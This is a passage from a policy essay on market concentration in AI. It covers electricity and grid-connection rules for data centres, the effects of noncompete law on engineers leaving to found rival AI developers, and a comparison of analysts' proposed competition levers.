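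PJM's capacity price gives a starting point for the cost. At $325 a day, one megawatt costs $118,625 a year. A new power plant needs money up front, so its yearly cost depends on the owner's interest rate. If a plant costs K per megawatt and the owner repays a loan in equal instalments over n years at interest rate r, then

yearly cost = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

John Ketchum, chief executive of the American power company NextEra, said in 2025 that a new gas plant cost about $2,400 per kilowatt, or $2.4 million per megawatt. With a 20-year loan for the full amount, the comparison looks like this:

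| Source of one megawatt | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| PJM auction, capped price | $119,000 |
| PJM auction, price without the cap | $202,000 |
| New gas plant, 5 per cent interest | $193,000 |
| New gas plant, 10 per cent interest | $282,000 |

The 10 per cent rate is realistic for a smaller company. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, sold bonds at 9.25 per cent in May 2025. On 100 MW, the company that borrows at 5 per cent saves about $8.9 million a year.

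The plant figures leave out fuel and staff, but the plant also produces electricity that the owner can use or sell. PJM credits a plant with less than its full output to allow for breakdowns, so meeting 100 MW of demand requires a plant somewhat larger than 100 MW.

The duty to pay for a power plant is expensive by household standards but fairly cheap for an AI company. At $2.4 million per megawatt, the plant adds only about 5 to 10 per cent to the cost of a data centre like the EU's gigafactories, so a company that can afford the chips can often afford the plant too.

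Long waits and long contracts are harder for smaller companies to manage. Manufacturers of gas turbines have waiting lists of several years, and a power company that builds a plant wants a customer who will still be in business decades later. In 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year contract that allowed Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. A small cloud company whose own customers sign for three years can't safely commit to buying power for 20.

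The duty would affect the smallest AI developers only indirectly. A start-up that rents a few hundred chips, or a university with a 10 MW computing centre, falls well below FERC's proposed 50 MW threshold. The firms most at risk are mid-sized cloud providers that want to build data centres of 50 to 200 MW and rent capacity to those start-ups. Regulators could help them by letting several companies share a new power plant, or by letting a utility build it and charge each data centre for its share.

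### Texas

Texas has its own grid, largely outside FERC's authority. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, applies to new users of 75 MW or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for a grid study, show that they control their site, disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state and provide financial security. The grid operator, ERCOT, can order large users that connect after 2025 to cut their demand in an emergency. A large user that wants to connect beside an existing power plant also needs state approval.

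The minimum study fee comes to $1,333 per megawatt for a 75 MW project and $100 per megawatt for a 1,000 MW project. Even the higher figure is trivial compared with the cost of the chips, so the fee alone will not keep out any serious company. The financial security requirement and the duty to cut demand matter more.

By late 2025 companies had asked ERCOT to connect more than 200,000 MW, over twice the highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid. Most of that will never be built. But each request can delay others while engineers study it, so a rule that removes projects unlikely to be built may help a small company that does intend to build.

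### When towns refuse

By CNBC's count, voters in 10 American states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, and nearly all went against the industry. Capital B, a news outlet, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

A local refusal stops small and large companies alike, but a large one can more easily try the next town. It also keeps the data centres it already has. Suppose, as an invented example, that refusals halve both companies' growth:

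| | Established company | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing capacity | 5,000 MW | 100 MW |
| Planned addition | 2,000 MW | 400 MW |
| Total without refusals | 7,000 MW | 500 MW |
| Total with refusals | 6,000 MW | 300 MW |

The established company loses more megawatts, but its lead grows from 14 times the newcomer's capacity to 20 times. Its lead would shrink if refusals mainly stopped the huge sites that only the leaders build. For example, a town that bans data centres above 100 MW would still allow a smaller cloud company to build. The count of 41 is not enough to predict the effect of the November votes, which depends on what each measure bans and whose projects it stops.

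### Ireland and France

In 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told the grid companies to consider location, on-site generation and flexibility when data centres applied for connections. EirGrid, the transmission operator, then effectively stopped offering data centres new connections around Dublin until 2028. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta already had data centres in the country.

Data centres' share of Irish electricity use rose from 14 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2024, because companies with earlier contracts could keep growing. This supports the idea that a freeze on new connections protects companies that are already connected. But established companies could still be refused permission to expand, as Google was in 2024 when South Dublin's council rejected another data centre, partly because grid capacity was limited.

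In December 2025 the Irish regulator replaced the near-freeze with conditions. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the power it requests. After a transition of up to six years, it must also cover 80 per cent of its yearly use with new renewable power in Ireland. This reopens the market to companies that can finance a power project as well as a data centre.

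France has done more to attract data centres. It has plenty of nuclear power, and the state owns the utility EDF. In February 2025 the government presented 35 suitable sites, and EDF offered land with about 2,000 MW of grid connections already available. The grid operator, RTE, also created a faster procedure for connecting very large users.

State-led grid connection can help challengers to the hyperscalers. Mistral, Nvidia, Bpifrance and the Emirati investment firm MGX announced a campus near Paris in May 2025 that could eventually draw 1,400 MW. But the project needs billions of euros, and a procedure for very large users doesn't help a company that wants 20 MW. France and Ireland differ too much in size and electricity supply for their rules alone to explain their different results.

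### Who gets the new capacity?

Figures on who owns data centres are incomplete. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that hyperscalers, a group it defines to include more than the three largest cloud companies, had 44 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, and it expected their share to reach 61 per cent by 2030. If total capacity doubled by then, hyperscalers would account for 78 per cent of the added capacity. The estimate covers all data centres, including those that do no AI work.

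In Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, companies' share of computing performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20 per cent. The dataset covers only a small part of the world's AI computing, and it doesn't separate the effect of electricity from that of money. Much of the shift happened before grid connections became the main bottleneck, so connection rules cannot be its main cause.

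The shortage, the prices and the entry requirements are well documented, but the claim that they make AI more concentrated is mostly inferred from who has cash, credit and existing sites. Utilities could make this claim testable by publishing the owner and main tenant of each large project when it applies, withdraws or connects. If smaller cloud providers withdrew more often than hyperscalers after a deposit or generation rule took effect, but not in neighbouring areas without the rule, that would be good evidence that the rule favoured the largest companies.

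## California's noncompete ban: who may leave and found a rival

A start-up that rents chips can leave the wait for electricity to its cloud provider, but it must hire its own engineers. Most people who have trained a frontier model already work for a company the start-up wants to compete with. Their employers may try to keep them with a noncompete clause, a contract term that bars an employee from joining or founding a rival for a set time after leaving. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) reports that in a 2014 survey, 35 per cent of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs had signed one.

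California has treated noncompete clauses as void since the 1870s. The main exception is that people who sell a business can still promise the buyer not to compete. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state.

### What companies use instead

Many employers in California instead hold on to staff by paying them partly in shares that vest, meaning that the employee receives them in stages. An engineer with a $4 million grant over four years who leaves after one year gives up $3 million. A large competitor can replace that with cash. A start-up with a 10 per cent chance of success would have to offer shares worth $30 million if it succeeded to match the $3 million on average. Vesting therefore discourages people from joining start-ups more than from moving between large companies.

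A long notice period has much the same effect as a noncompete, because the employee still works for the old company and can't join a rival. These periods are more common in Britain than in California, where most staff can leave immediately.

A company can also sue over trade secrets, but Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, explains why this rarely stops people from changing jobs. The employer has to show that the information was secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect it and that the new employer used it. A court may struggle to separate a secret from an engineer's general skill. The employer has a much better case if somebody copied files. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, accused a former engineer of this when it sued Uber in 2017, and Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million.

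Suing former employees can also put off the engineers a company hopes to hire. In 1997, 11 programmers left the database company Informix for Oracle. According to Oracle, Informix sued them all. Oracle then bought advertisements advising Informix to hire programmers instead of lawyers.

Some companies agreed not to recruit each other's employees. The Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of this in 2010, and they agreed to stop. Four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by engineers. The companies took a serious legal risk to get some of the protection that California's noncompete ban denied them, which suggests that the ban made a difference.

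### Silicon Valley and Route 128

In 1965 technology companies around Route 128, a highway near Boston, employed roughly three times as many people as those in Silicon Valley. By 1975 Silicon Valley employed about 15 per cent more, and over the next 15 years it added three times as many technology jobs as Route 128. Gilson argues that Silicon Valley pulled ahead because Massachusetts enforced noncompetes and California did not.

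Much of what an engineer knows is hard to write down, so it spreads when people change jobs. In the 1970s, more than 35 per cent of staff at Silicon Valley's electronics firms left each year. Every company would like to recruit its competitors' engineers while keeping its own, so none has a reason to give up noncompetes on its own. California law bans them for all companies. Early Silicon Valley employers sued departing staff and accepted the constant movement only after the lawsuits failed.

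AnnaLee Saxenian, whose research Gilson drew on, gave more weight to culture. In her account, Boston's engineers expected to spend a career at one firm, while people in Silicon Valley admired those who left to start their own. Stanford University's close ties to business also helped Silicon Valley, and Route 128 suffered when personal computers replaced the minicomputers that its largest companies made. Gilson replies that the law shaped the culture of job-hopping.

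Comparing two regions cannot settle this, because they differed in too many ways. North Dakota and Oklahoma also ban noncompetes but have no Silicon Valley, so a ban is not enough by itself. Gilson warned that copying California's law might not work for other regions.

### When states changed their laws

Michigan offers better evidence because it seems to have changed its law by accident. A state that changes its law deliberately may be responding to the same economic trends that affect how often people change jobs. Michigan had banned noncompetes since 1905, and in March 1985 its legislature repealed the ban as part of a general antitrust reform. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found no mention of noncompetes as a motive in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis, and two Michigan lawyers told them that nobody had been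 thinking about the clauses.

Three researchers used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had worked in Michigan or in ten other states that did not enforce noncompetes. They counted a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. An early draft of their paper reported that Michigan's repeal of its noncompete ban reduced job changes by 19.8 per cent among the state's inventors outside the car industry, relative to the other states. The effect was stronger for inventors who, like many AI researchers, had narrow specialities and were most likely to find new jobs at competitors.

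Michigan inventors' mobility rose, but more slowly than in the comparison states. Those states included California, whose technology boom may explain part of the gap. The study also counted moves between large companies, which do not create new competitors.

A noncompete clause can waste workers' skills even when it does not stop them from leaving. After Michigan repealed its ban on noncompetes, technical workers became more likely to switch industry, and those who switched earned less, according to *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016). An AI researcher who worked in another industry until a clause expired would return to a field that had advanced in the meantime.

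In July 2015, Hawaii banned new noncompetes for employees of technology businesses, mainly software companies. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared these workers with workers in other industries in Hawaii and with technology workers in other states. The ban increased job mobility by 11 per cent and the pay of new hires by 4 per cent.

Software workers are more like AI developers than most of Michigan's inventors were, but the Hawaiian data cover less than two years after the ban, and the measure of mobility included people who lost their jobs. Economic Innovation Group's *The Effects of Noncompete Agreement Reforms* (2023) points out that Hawaii also banned clauses that stop departing employees from recruiting their colleagues. That second ban may matter just as much for AI, because founders usually want to bring colleagues with them.

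Unlike these two studies, *Noncompete Covenants* (Samila and Sorenson, 2011) counted new companies, in American metropolitan areas from 1993 to 2002. According to the FTC's later summary, a 1 per cent increase in venture capital raised the number of new firms by 0.8 per cent where states enforced noncompetes and by 2.3 per cent where they did not. Investors put money where they already expect start-ups to succeed, which could make venture capital's effect look larger than it is. To address this, Samila and Sorenson used changes in funding that came from the investment returns of endowments, which often back venture capital funds.

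But the study compared states whose laws did not change, so California's other advantages could explain some of the difference. The start-ups it covered also needed far less money than a company that trains large models. For AI, the result suggests only that plentiful investment produces more new firms when experienced people are free to leave their jobs.

Johnson and colleagues studied every change in how strictly American states enforced noncompetes between 1991 and 2014. Most of the changes came from court rulings. An average move towards stricter enforcement had these effects:

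| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them | Down 16 to 18 per cent |
| Inventors' job changes | Down 3.5 per cent |
| New business sites in innovative industries | Down 3.1 per cent |
| Jobs created at those new sites | Down 7.0 per cent |
| Research spending at listed companies, relative to assets | Up 10.4 per cent |

The last row supports the main argument for noncompetes, that companies invest more in research when staff cannot take the results to a competitor. But the same listed companies produced fewer patents despite spending more.

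Patents fell about five times as much as job changes did. The fall in job changes looks too small to explain this, unless the moves that stopped were unusually valuable. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in AI, because developers keep much of their best work secret or publish it without patenting it.

Researchers disagree about whether stricter enforcement of noncompetes hurts innovation more at start-ups or at established companies. Johnson and colleagues found that the effect on patents was about twice as large for start-ups as for other companies. Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, also found that stricter enforcement reduced innovation, especially the most novel kind. In an earlier draft, they traced the effect mainly to established companies.

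### AI developers whose founders left a rival

Several leading AI developers began when people left another one.

| Developer | Launch | Where founders had worked | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | San Francisco |
| Mistral | 2023 | Google DeepMind and Meta | Paris |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | OpenAI, among others | Palo Alto and Tel Aviv |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | OpenAI, among others | San Francisco |
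| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | Google DeepMind | London |

OpenAI recruited one of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, from Google in 2015. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence about five weeks later. An enforceable one-year noncompete would have made him wait until May 2025 to start it. A founder who waits a year loses much of the advantage of knowing how the latest models work.

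California's rule made these departures easier, but the founders also needed investors willing to spend heavily on compute. Two of the five companies started in countries that enforce noncompetes, as did AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun set up in Paris after leaving Meta at the end of 2025.

Immigration law can keep people from leaving to found a rival even when employment law allows it. The H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, depends on an employer's sponsorship, and a person who leaves a job usually has 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Founders can have their own company sponsor them, but if they control it, the first approval lasts at most 18 months. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for workers outside the US. Google can easily afford the fee, but a start-up with $2 million would spend 5 per cent of its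 money on it.

### Britain, France and China

British courts enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's business. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind used noncompetes of up to a year for some of its British staff, and paid them during that time. Google said it used the clauses selectively. Paying people not to work is fairer to them, but it favours rich employers. Keeping ten researchers on £300,000 each away from competitors for a year costs £3 million, which few start-ups could afford.

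In 2023 the British government proposed limiting noncompetes to three months but did not legislate. The proposal did not limit notice periods, so employers could have replaced a long noncompete with a long notice period. In November 2025 the next government asked for views on several options, including a limit and a complete ban.

A French employer must pay former staff while a noncompete binds them, so it has a reason to waive the clause for anyone who isn't a major threat. That may have helped Mistral's founders, who were not yet famous.

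China allows noncompetes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who know confidential information, and requires the employer to pay the people it restricts. Alibaba reportedly began arbitration in 2024 against a former leader of its Qwen team who had joined ByteDance. Even so, former SenseTime staff founded MiniMax, and a former Microsoft executive founded StepFun. China's many AI developers are good evidence that a country can have vigorous competition in AI without banning noncompetes, at least when investors and local governments are eager to fund new companies.

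### The failed federal ban and new state laws

In April 2024 the FTC issued a rule banning almost all noncompetes in the United States, and predicted that it would lead to more than 8,500 additional businesses a year. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down that August, holding that the agency had no power to make it. In September 2025 the FTC, by then under new leadership, voted three to one to drop its appeals. It now brings cases against individual employers instead, according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Shifts Approach to Non-Compete Enforcement*.

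In March 2026 Washington, home to Microsoft and Amazon, became the seventh state with a comprehensive ban on noncompetes, by WorldatWork's count. Its earlier law allowed noncompetes of up to 18 months for anyone earning more than about $127,000, as Cooley's *What Employers Should Know About Washington's New Ban on Noncompete Agreements* (2026) explains. That protected many ordinary workers but not well-paid AI engineers. From 30 June 2027 nearly all noncompetes will be void, including those already signed, according to Akin Gump's *Washington State Enacts Near-Total Ban on Non-Compete Agreements* (2026). The law will also stop employers from making people forfeit pay or benefits for joining a competitor, a common substitute for noncompetes that Parsons Behle's *Washington State Noncompete Ban to Take Effect June 30, 2027* describes.

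Virginia has taken a smaller step. Since July 2026, employers there have generally had to offer severance pay for a noncompete to be enforceable, unless they dismissed the employee for cause (Djuric (2026), in *Virginia and Washington*). Florida, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that lets companies bind many highly paid employees to noncompetes for up to four years.

Washington's noncompete ban, which takes effect in June 2027, could provide the first good test of such a ban's effects in AI. Researchers could compare how often Microsoft's and Amazon's AI staff in Washington leave to found or join start-ups before and after the ban, using the same companies' California staff as a comparison group.

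### Can start-ups keep their own staff?

California's ban lets engineers leave Google to found a rival, but it also lets Google or another large company hire them away from the startup. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from several competitors, reportedly making some offers worth more than $100 million. Daniel Gross, one of Safe Superintelligence's three founders, joined Meta that year. Thinking Machines lost one co-founder to Meta in October 2025 and others to OpenAI in January 2026, less than a year after its launch. A large company can also hire most of a startup's team at once in a deal that licenses the startup's technology, as Nvidia did with Groq.

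Noncompetes would give start-ups some protection, but a rich competitor can often buy an employee out of one. The FTC describes research by Liyan Shi in which chief executives' new employers in effect did this. A $5 million release would take 5 per cent of a start-up's $100 million budget, but only 0.05 per cent of a large company's $10 billion budget. A start-up would receive such a payment when it lost an engineer and make one when it hired from a large company. Since most experienced people start out at large companies, start-ups would probably pay more often than they were paid.

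Most of the evidence suggests that stricter enforcement of noncompetes holds back new firms. In Johnson and colleagues' figures, it reduced jobs at new business sites by more than it reduced the number of sites. If protection from poaching outweighed the harm to new businesses, they should have grown faster. According to the FTC, Jessica Jeffers found that stricter enforcement reduced the entry of new technology and professional firms by 10 per cent. But Jeffers (2018), in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship*, also found that existing knowledge-intensive companies invested more.

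According to the FTC's summary of a study by Hyo Kang and Lee Fleming, large businesses entered Florida 8.5 per cent more often, and small ones 5.6 per cent less often, after the state made noncompetes easier to enforce in the 1990s. Some of those businesses had moved from elsewhere, so the national effect is unclear. Gerald Carlino found that noncompete enforcement had no significant effect on new firms in Michigan.

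Some evidence suggests that noncompetes also screen out weaker start-ups. In *Enforcing Covenants Not to Compete*, Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara used law firms as a comparison because no American state enforces noncompetes against departing lawyers. They found that in states that enforced noncompetes more strictly, people founded fewer companies in the industry they had left, but those companies were larger. A few well-funded developers might challenge OpenAI or Google more effectively than many small ones.

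These studies support the view that banning noncompetes leads to more new companies. They are weaker evidence that new AI developers will keep their founders long enough to compete, because none of them covers an industry in which a company might offer one engineer more than a start-up raises in its first funding round.

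## Which levers analysts think matter most

Noncompete bans are among the few levers whose effects researchers have measured before and after a change in the law, but analysts who advise governments on AI seldom put them first. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek included restrictions on noncompete clauses in a long list of suggestions. Others start with cloud computing, mergers or the terms on which developers sell access to their models, and some would hold off on new rules.

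### Starting with the cloud

*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes three goals for American policy: more competition among compute providers, fairer conditions for developers of models and applications, and open distribution channels such as app stores.

Corrigan argues that building a cloud computing business costs so much up front that the market may be a natural monopoly. New private clouds could take years to emerge, and the market might then consolidate again. Corrigan would therefore first make the existing providers compete harder, by requiring their systems to work together and banning exit fees and contract terms that trap customers. Corrigan also describes a government-run cloud, which would compete with private ones as the US Postal Service competes with private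 carriers.

Corrigan suggests helping smaller developers by separating cloud businesses from their parent companies, funding research on models that need less compute, and supporting open models through grants and purchasing. Bans on self-preferencing, where a platform favours its own products, would keep distribution open. For these bans, Corrigan prefers standing rules to lawsuits, because a lawsuit takes years and binds only a few companies. Europe's record supports the point about how many companies are bound better than the point about speed, since even with the standing rules of the Digital Markets Act, the Commission needed 28 months to fine Google.

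Corrigan's best historical evidence comes from a 1956 settlement that made AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, license more than 7,800 patents for free. The economist Martin Watzinger and his colleagues found that follow-on innovation rose by 15 per cent outside telecommunications, and that much of the new patenting came from small and medium-sized companies. But they found no such gain in telephone equipment, where AT&T still controlled the market. By analogy, free model weights may do little for a start-up that can reach its customers only through a competitor's phone or cloud.

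The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, wants governments to do more than make switching easier. Its *Engineering the Cloud Commons* compares the cloud to electricity and calls for governments to regulate it as a utility. For Europe, von Thun and Colville's *Taming the Hyperscalers* proposes a duty to serve everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It also calls for Amazon, Google and Microsoft to give up their cloud businesses or run them as separate units. The institute welcomed the EU's move against Amazon and Microsoft in June 2026, but its *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* warns that leaving out Google would give it an unfair advantage.

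### Equal treatment by model developers

A start-up that builds an application on another company's model may end up competing with its supplier. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, want a law that bars such suppliers from discriminating unfairly in price, speed or quality. The law would also bar them from cutting off customers for competing with them, or using customers' data to copy those customers' products. Ramzanali and Wheeler compare the rule to the duties that governments once placed on railways, telegraphs and telephones.

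Their main example is Windsurf, a coding company. Anthropic cut off its access to Claude in mid-2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. The case shows that an AI supplier can cut off a customer, but also how the AI market differs from the railways. A farmer in the 1880s often had only one line within reach, while Windsurf could still use other developers' models.

An equal-treatment rule would need exceptions. A developer short of chips has to ration them, and a competitor might invoke the rule to get the access it needs to distil the model.

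Charging every application the same price may also fail to protect competitors. Suppose a task costs a developer $4 to run, and the developer charges every application $10, including its own coding assistant. If it then sells the assistant's work for $9 a task, an independent company that matches that price loses $1 each time. The developer's assistant also loses $1 on paper, but the developer as a whole makes $5. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze.

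Structural separation would prevent it, because an assistant company with different owners would really lose the dollar. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several versions. Cloud companies might have to sell their cloud businesses or stay out of foundation models, while model developers might have to stay out of related markets. Only the restriction on model developers would deal with the coding assistant in the example.

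Separation has drawbacks, though. Customers may pay two profit margins where they paid one, and splitting Amazon's cloud from its models would not create another cloud provider. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that Google's integration also produced chips that compete with Nvidia's. A badly designed split could weaken that competition.

Vipra and Korinek would break up companies only if other measures failed. In 2023 they recommended keeping the market open to entrants while regulating the leading developers somewhat like utilities, with rules on quality, safety and equal access. They also suggested requiring developers to invest in safety research in proportion to their risks, much as banks must hold capital. They were more cautious about price caps, because regulators would struggle to estimate costs that change so quickly.

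### Reasons to wait

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research centre, doubts the case for early intervention. *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, on ICLE's blog Truth on the Market, argues that partnerships and minority investments can help challengers get what they need to compete. A regulator that threatens every such deal might protect today's leading developers from the large technology companies. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, also recommends judging cases individually, on evidence of their effects, because competition in AI is still fluid.

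ICLE's *Clouded Judgment* (2026) applies this scepticism to the EU's cloud investigations. A shop on an online marketplace reaches its customers through the marketplace, but a company that runs its software on Amazon's servers uses the servers as an input. ICLE argues that if dependence alone made a supplier a gatekeeper, electricity companies and makers of payroll software would qualify too.

That is a good objection to using the Digital Markets Act, but a weak argument against regulating the cloud at all, because governments regulate electricity networks without calling them gatekeepers. In *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, Manganelli (2026) also thinks the Act fits cloud computing badly, but concludes that the cloud needs neutrality rules.

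ICLE's market evidence bears more directly on whether rules are necessary. ICLE cites falling quality-adjusted prices, shifting market shares and customers who use several clouds. Shifting shares and the use of several clouds are better signs of competition than falling prices, because prices can fall with the cost of chips while profit margins stay high.

At the model layer, Goldstein and Salib recommend doing "nothing, at least for now". They start by comparing training costs with the size of the market. They suggest that a leading model might cost $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and might spend $5 billion answering users. The earlier formula for how many firms can cover their training costs then gives

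N ≤ ($13 billion − $5 billion) / $1 billion = 8

even if OpenAI's sales were the whole market. The true number is probably lower, because developers also pay for research, staff and failed experiments.

Goldstein and Salib also think user data matters less than it did. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which trains them on problems with checkable answers, so progress depends more on building good training environments than on having the most users. They argue that some temporary market power is useful because the hope of high profits encourages innovation, as it does with patents.

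### The case for one joint project

Some people want fewer frontier developers. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member countries would share the benefits and ban such work elsewhere. By contrast, the "Airbus for AI" described earlier would add a competitor and let the others keep developing AI.

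The safety argument for concentration rests partly on Vipra and Korinek's point that competition can make developers rush. More developers also mean more chances of a disaster. If each of four developers had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single project with the same standards.

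The arithmetic depends on a monopoly being as careful as a company whose customers could leave. A single project might also hide its mistakes more easily, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered whether the West's leading projects should merge. They thought the overall effect was very unclear but tentatively opposed a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power. A joint Western project also wouldn't end the race with China.

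### Oligopoly profits as public money

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, examines another possible benefit of concentration: a few very profitable companies might be easier to tax for the public's benefit. The central condition, in simplified form, is

Θ × (1 − c) × (R + θ/ε) ≥ b

Here b is the cost of payments to the public as a share of national output, and R is the income from AI capital, also as a share of output. R rises as AI becomes more productive and can do more tasks. The government captures a share Θ of that income through taxes or ownership, after a share c has gone to operating and compliance costs.

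The term θ/ε is the extra profit from market power. θ is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index divided by 10,000, so it equals 1 for a monopoly and 0.25 for four equal firms. ε measures how much customers cut their purchases when prices rise. A more concentrated market has a larger θ and therefore more profit to tax.

Nayebi's main example is a payment of $12,000 a year to every American adult, which would cost about 11 per cent of output. With Θ at 14.5 per cent and c at 60 per cent, AI in the model must be 5.6 times as productive at automatable tasks as today's automation to fund this. Raising Θ to 33 per cent lowers the requirement to 3.2 times. A market of four equal firms, with ε at 1, lowers it only from 5.6 to about 5.1 times, so better tax collection reduces the required productivity far more than an oligopoly does.

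The 5.6 figure cannot work as a practical threshold. The government in that example captures 14.5 per cent of the 40 per cent of AI income left after costs, or 5.8 per cent of AI income. To raise 11 per cent of national output, it would need AI income equal to 190 per cent of output, which is impossible because income earned within an economy cannot exceed its output. Even at a 33 per cent capture rate, AI income would have to reach 83 per cent of output.

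The basic logic holds, because larger profits give a government more to tax. But in the model, going from ten equal firms to four adds profit worth 15 per cent of output, and the government would keep less than 1 per cent. Customers would pay for the extra profit through higher prices. Nayebi leaves their losses out of the calculation and says explicitly that the result is not an endorsement of concentration.

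### Rankings and lists

The table shows who stresses each lever and why.

| Lever | Who stresses it | Claimed mechanism | Layer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier cloud switching | Corrigan | Providers must compete to keep customers | Cloud | Theory and market shares |
| Utility rules for the cloud | Open Markets Institute | Everyone gets fair access | Cloud | Analogy with electricity |
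| Structural separation | von Thun and Colville; AI Now Institute | Suppliers lose the motive to favour their own products | Cloud, models and applications | Theory |
| Equal treatment by model developers | Ramzanali and Wheeler | Suppliers cannot shut out competing applications | Models and applications | Analogy with railways and telephones; Windsurf |
| Bans on self-preferencing | Corrigan | New products can reach users | Applications | Past cases against platforms |
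| Forced patent licensing | Corrigan, as a precedent | Newcomers can build on a leader's inventions | Technology generally | Natural experiment with AT&T |
| Noncompete limits | Vipra and Korinek | Skilled staff can join or found rivals | Models | California's example |
| Case-by-case enforcement | C.D. Howe Institute | Authorities act only on evidence of harm | All | Market conditions |
| No new competition rules for now | Goldstein and Salib | Followers limit prices, and profits fund innovation | Models | Theory and market data |
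| Taxes or public ownership | Nayebi | The public receives part of AI income | Whole economy | Calibrated model |
| One joint project | Hausenloy and colleagues | Developers stop racing | Frontier models | Theory |

Few of these analysts rank the levers. Corrigan puts competition among existing clouds ahead of creating new private ones, and Vipra and Korinek put break-ups last. Nayebi compares tax collection with market structure within one model. AI Now Institute's toolkit lists levers without ranking them, and Ramzanali and Wheeler argue for one rule without comparing it with the alternatives.

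The OECD also lists measures without ranking them, including better access to data, compute and skills, fewer barriers to investment by small firms, interoperability, and closer scrutiny of partnerships and acquisitions. It adds that competition authorities should work with energy regulators, since a shortage of electricity can weaken competition further down the supply chain.

None of these recommendations is based on a survey of experts or a common scoring of the levers, and counting how many lists include a lever would be a poor substitute. The evidence on noncompetes is much more direct than the evidence for separating cloud businesses, though it measures how many companies people start, not whether those companies could challenge Amazon.

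### What the disagreements turn on

Some of these positions conflict less than they seem to. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud services out of their analysis, so a government could follow their advice on models and still regulate the cloud as the Open Markets Institute wants. Analysts do disagree about whether controlling an input lets its owner decide which developers survive. Ramzanali (2026) thinks companies that own much of the supply chain are now largely beyond the reach of conventional antitrust law, while ICLE thinks customers can still switch providers.

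At the model layer, much depends on how long a lead lasts. Goldstein and Salib argue that a model as good as the leader's is cheap to train six months later, and cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level halves every eight months. On that trend,

cost after t months = original cost × (1/2)^(t/8)

so matching a $1 billion model would cost about $595 million after six months and $125 million after two years. Halving alone does not make a six-month follower cheap. DeepSeek's V3 did better than the trend, surpassing GPT-4 after 21 months for just over $5 million instead of about $16 million. But that sum leaves out earlier research, and the crackdown on distillation may make following harder.

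A follower also needs customers. Wheeler's *From open internet to open intelligence* (Brookings, 2026) cites a finding that closed models had about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue. On those figures, customers paid about six times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open ones. If they paid more for better quality, the leaders have to keep improving to justify the higher price. If they paid more because switching was too difficult, a leader could keep them after losing its technical lead, and rules on switching would matter more than Goldstein and Salib suggest.

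The same uncertainty affects how the two sides use research on innovation. Corrigan cites a study in which competition increases innovation up to a point and then reduces it. Both Corrigan's call for more competition and Goldstein and Salib's defence of temporary profits are consistent with that finding. They disagree about whether competition in AI has passed that point, and neither side measures it.

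Analysts describe the same dilemma about timing but disagree on how soon governments should act. ICLE and the OECD both recognise that early action can distort a young market and late action can leave a dominant company in place. In *AI and Market Concentration*, von Thun, Radsch and Nie consider delay the greater danger and want governments to use their existing powers now. The case for acting early is stronger for some levers than for others, because an early merger review is easier to reverse than a break-up.

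Analysts also differ over whose power they fear. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warn in *Artificial Power*, an AI Now Institute report, that people campaigning against corporate power must confront the AI industry or "lose the end game". Korinek and Vipra also fear corporate power. If companies are the main danger, a public cloud or a licensing authority looks like protection.

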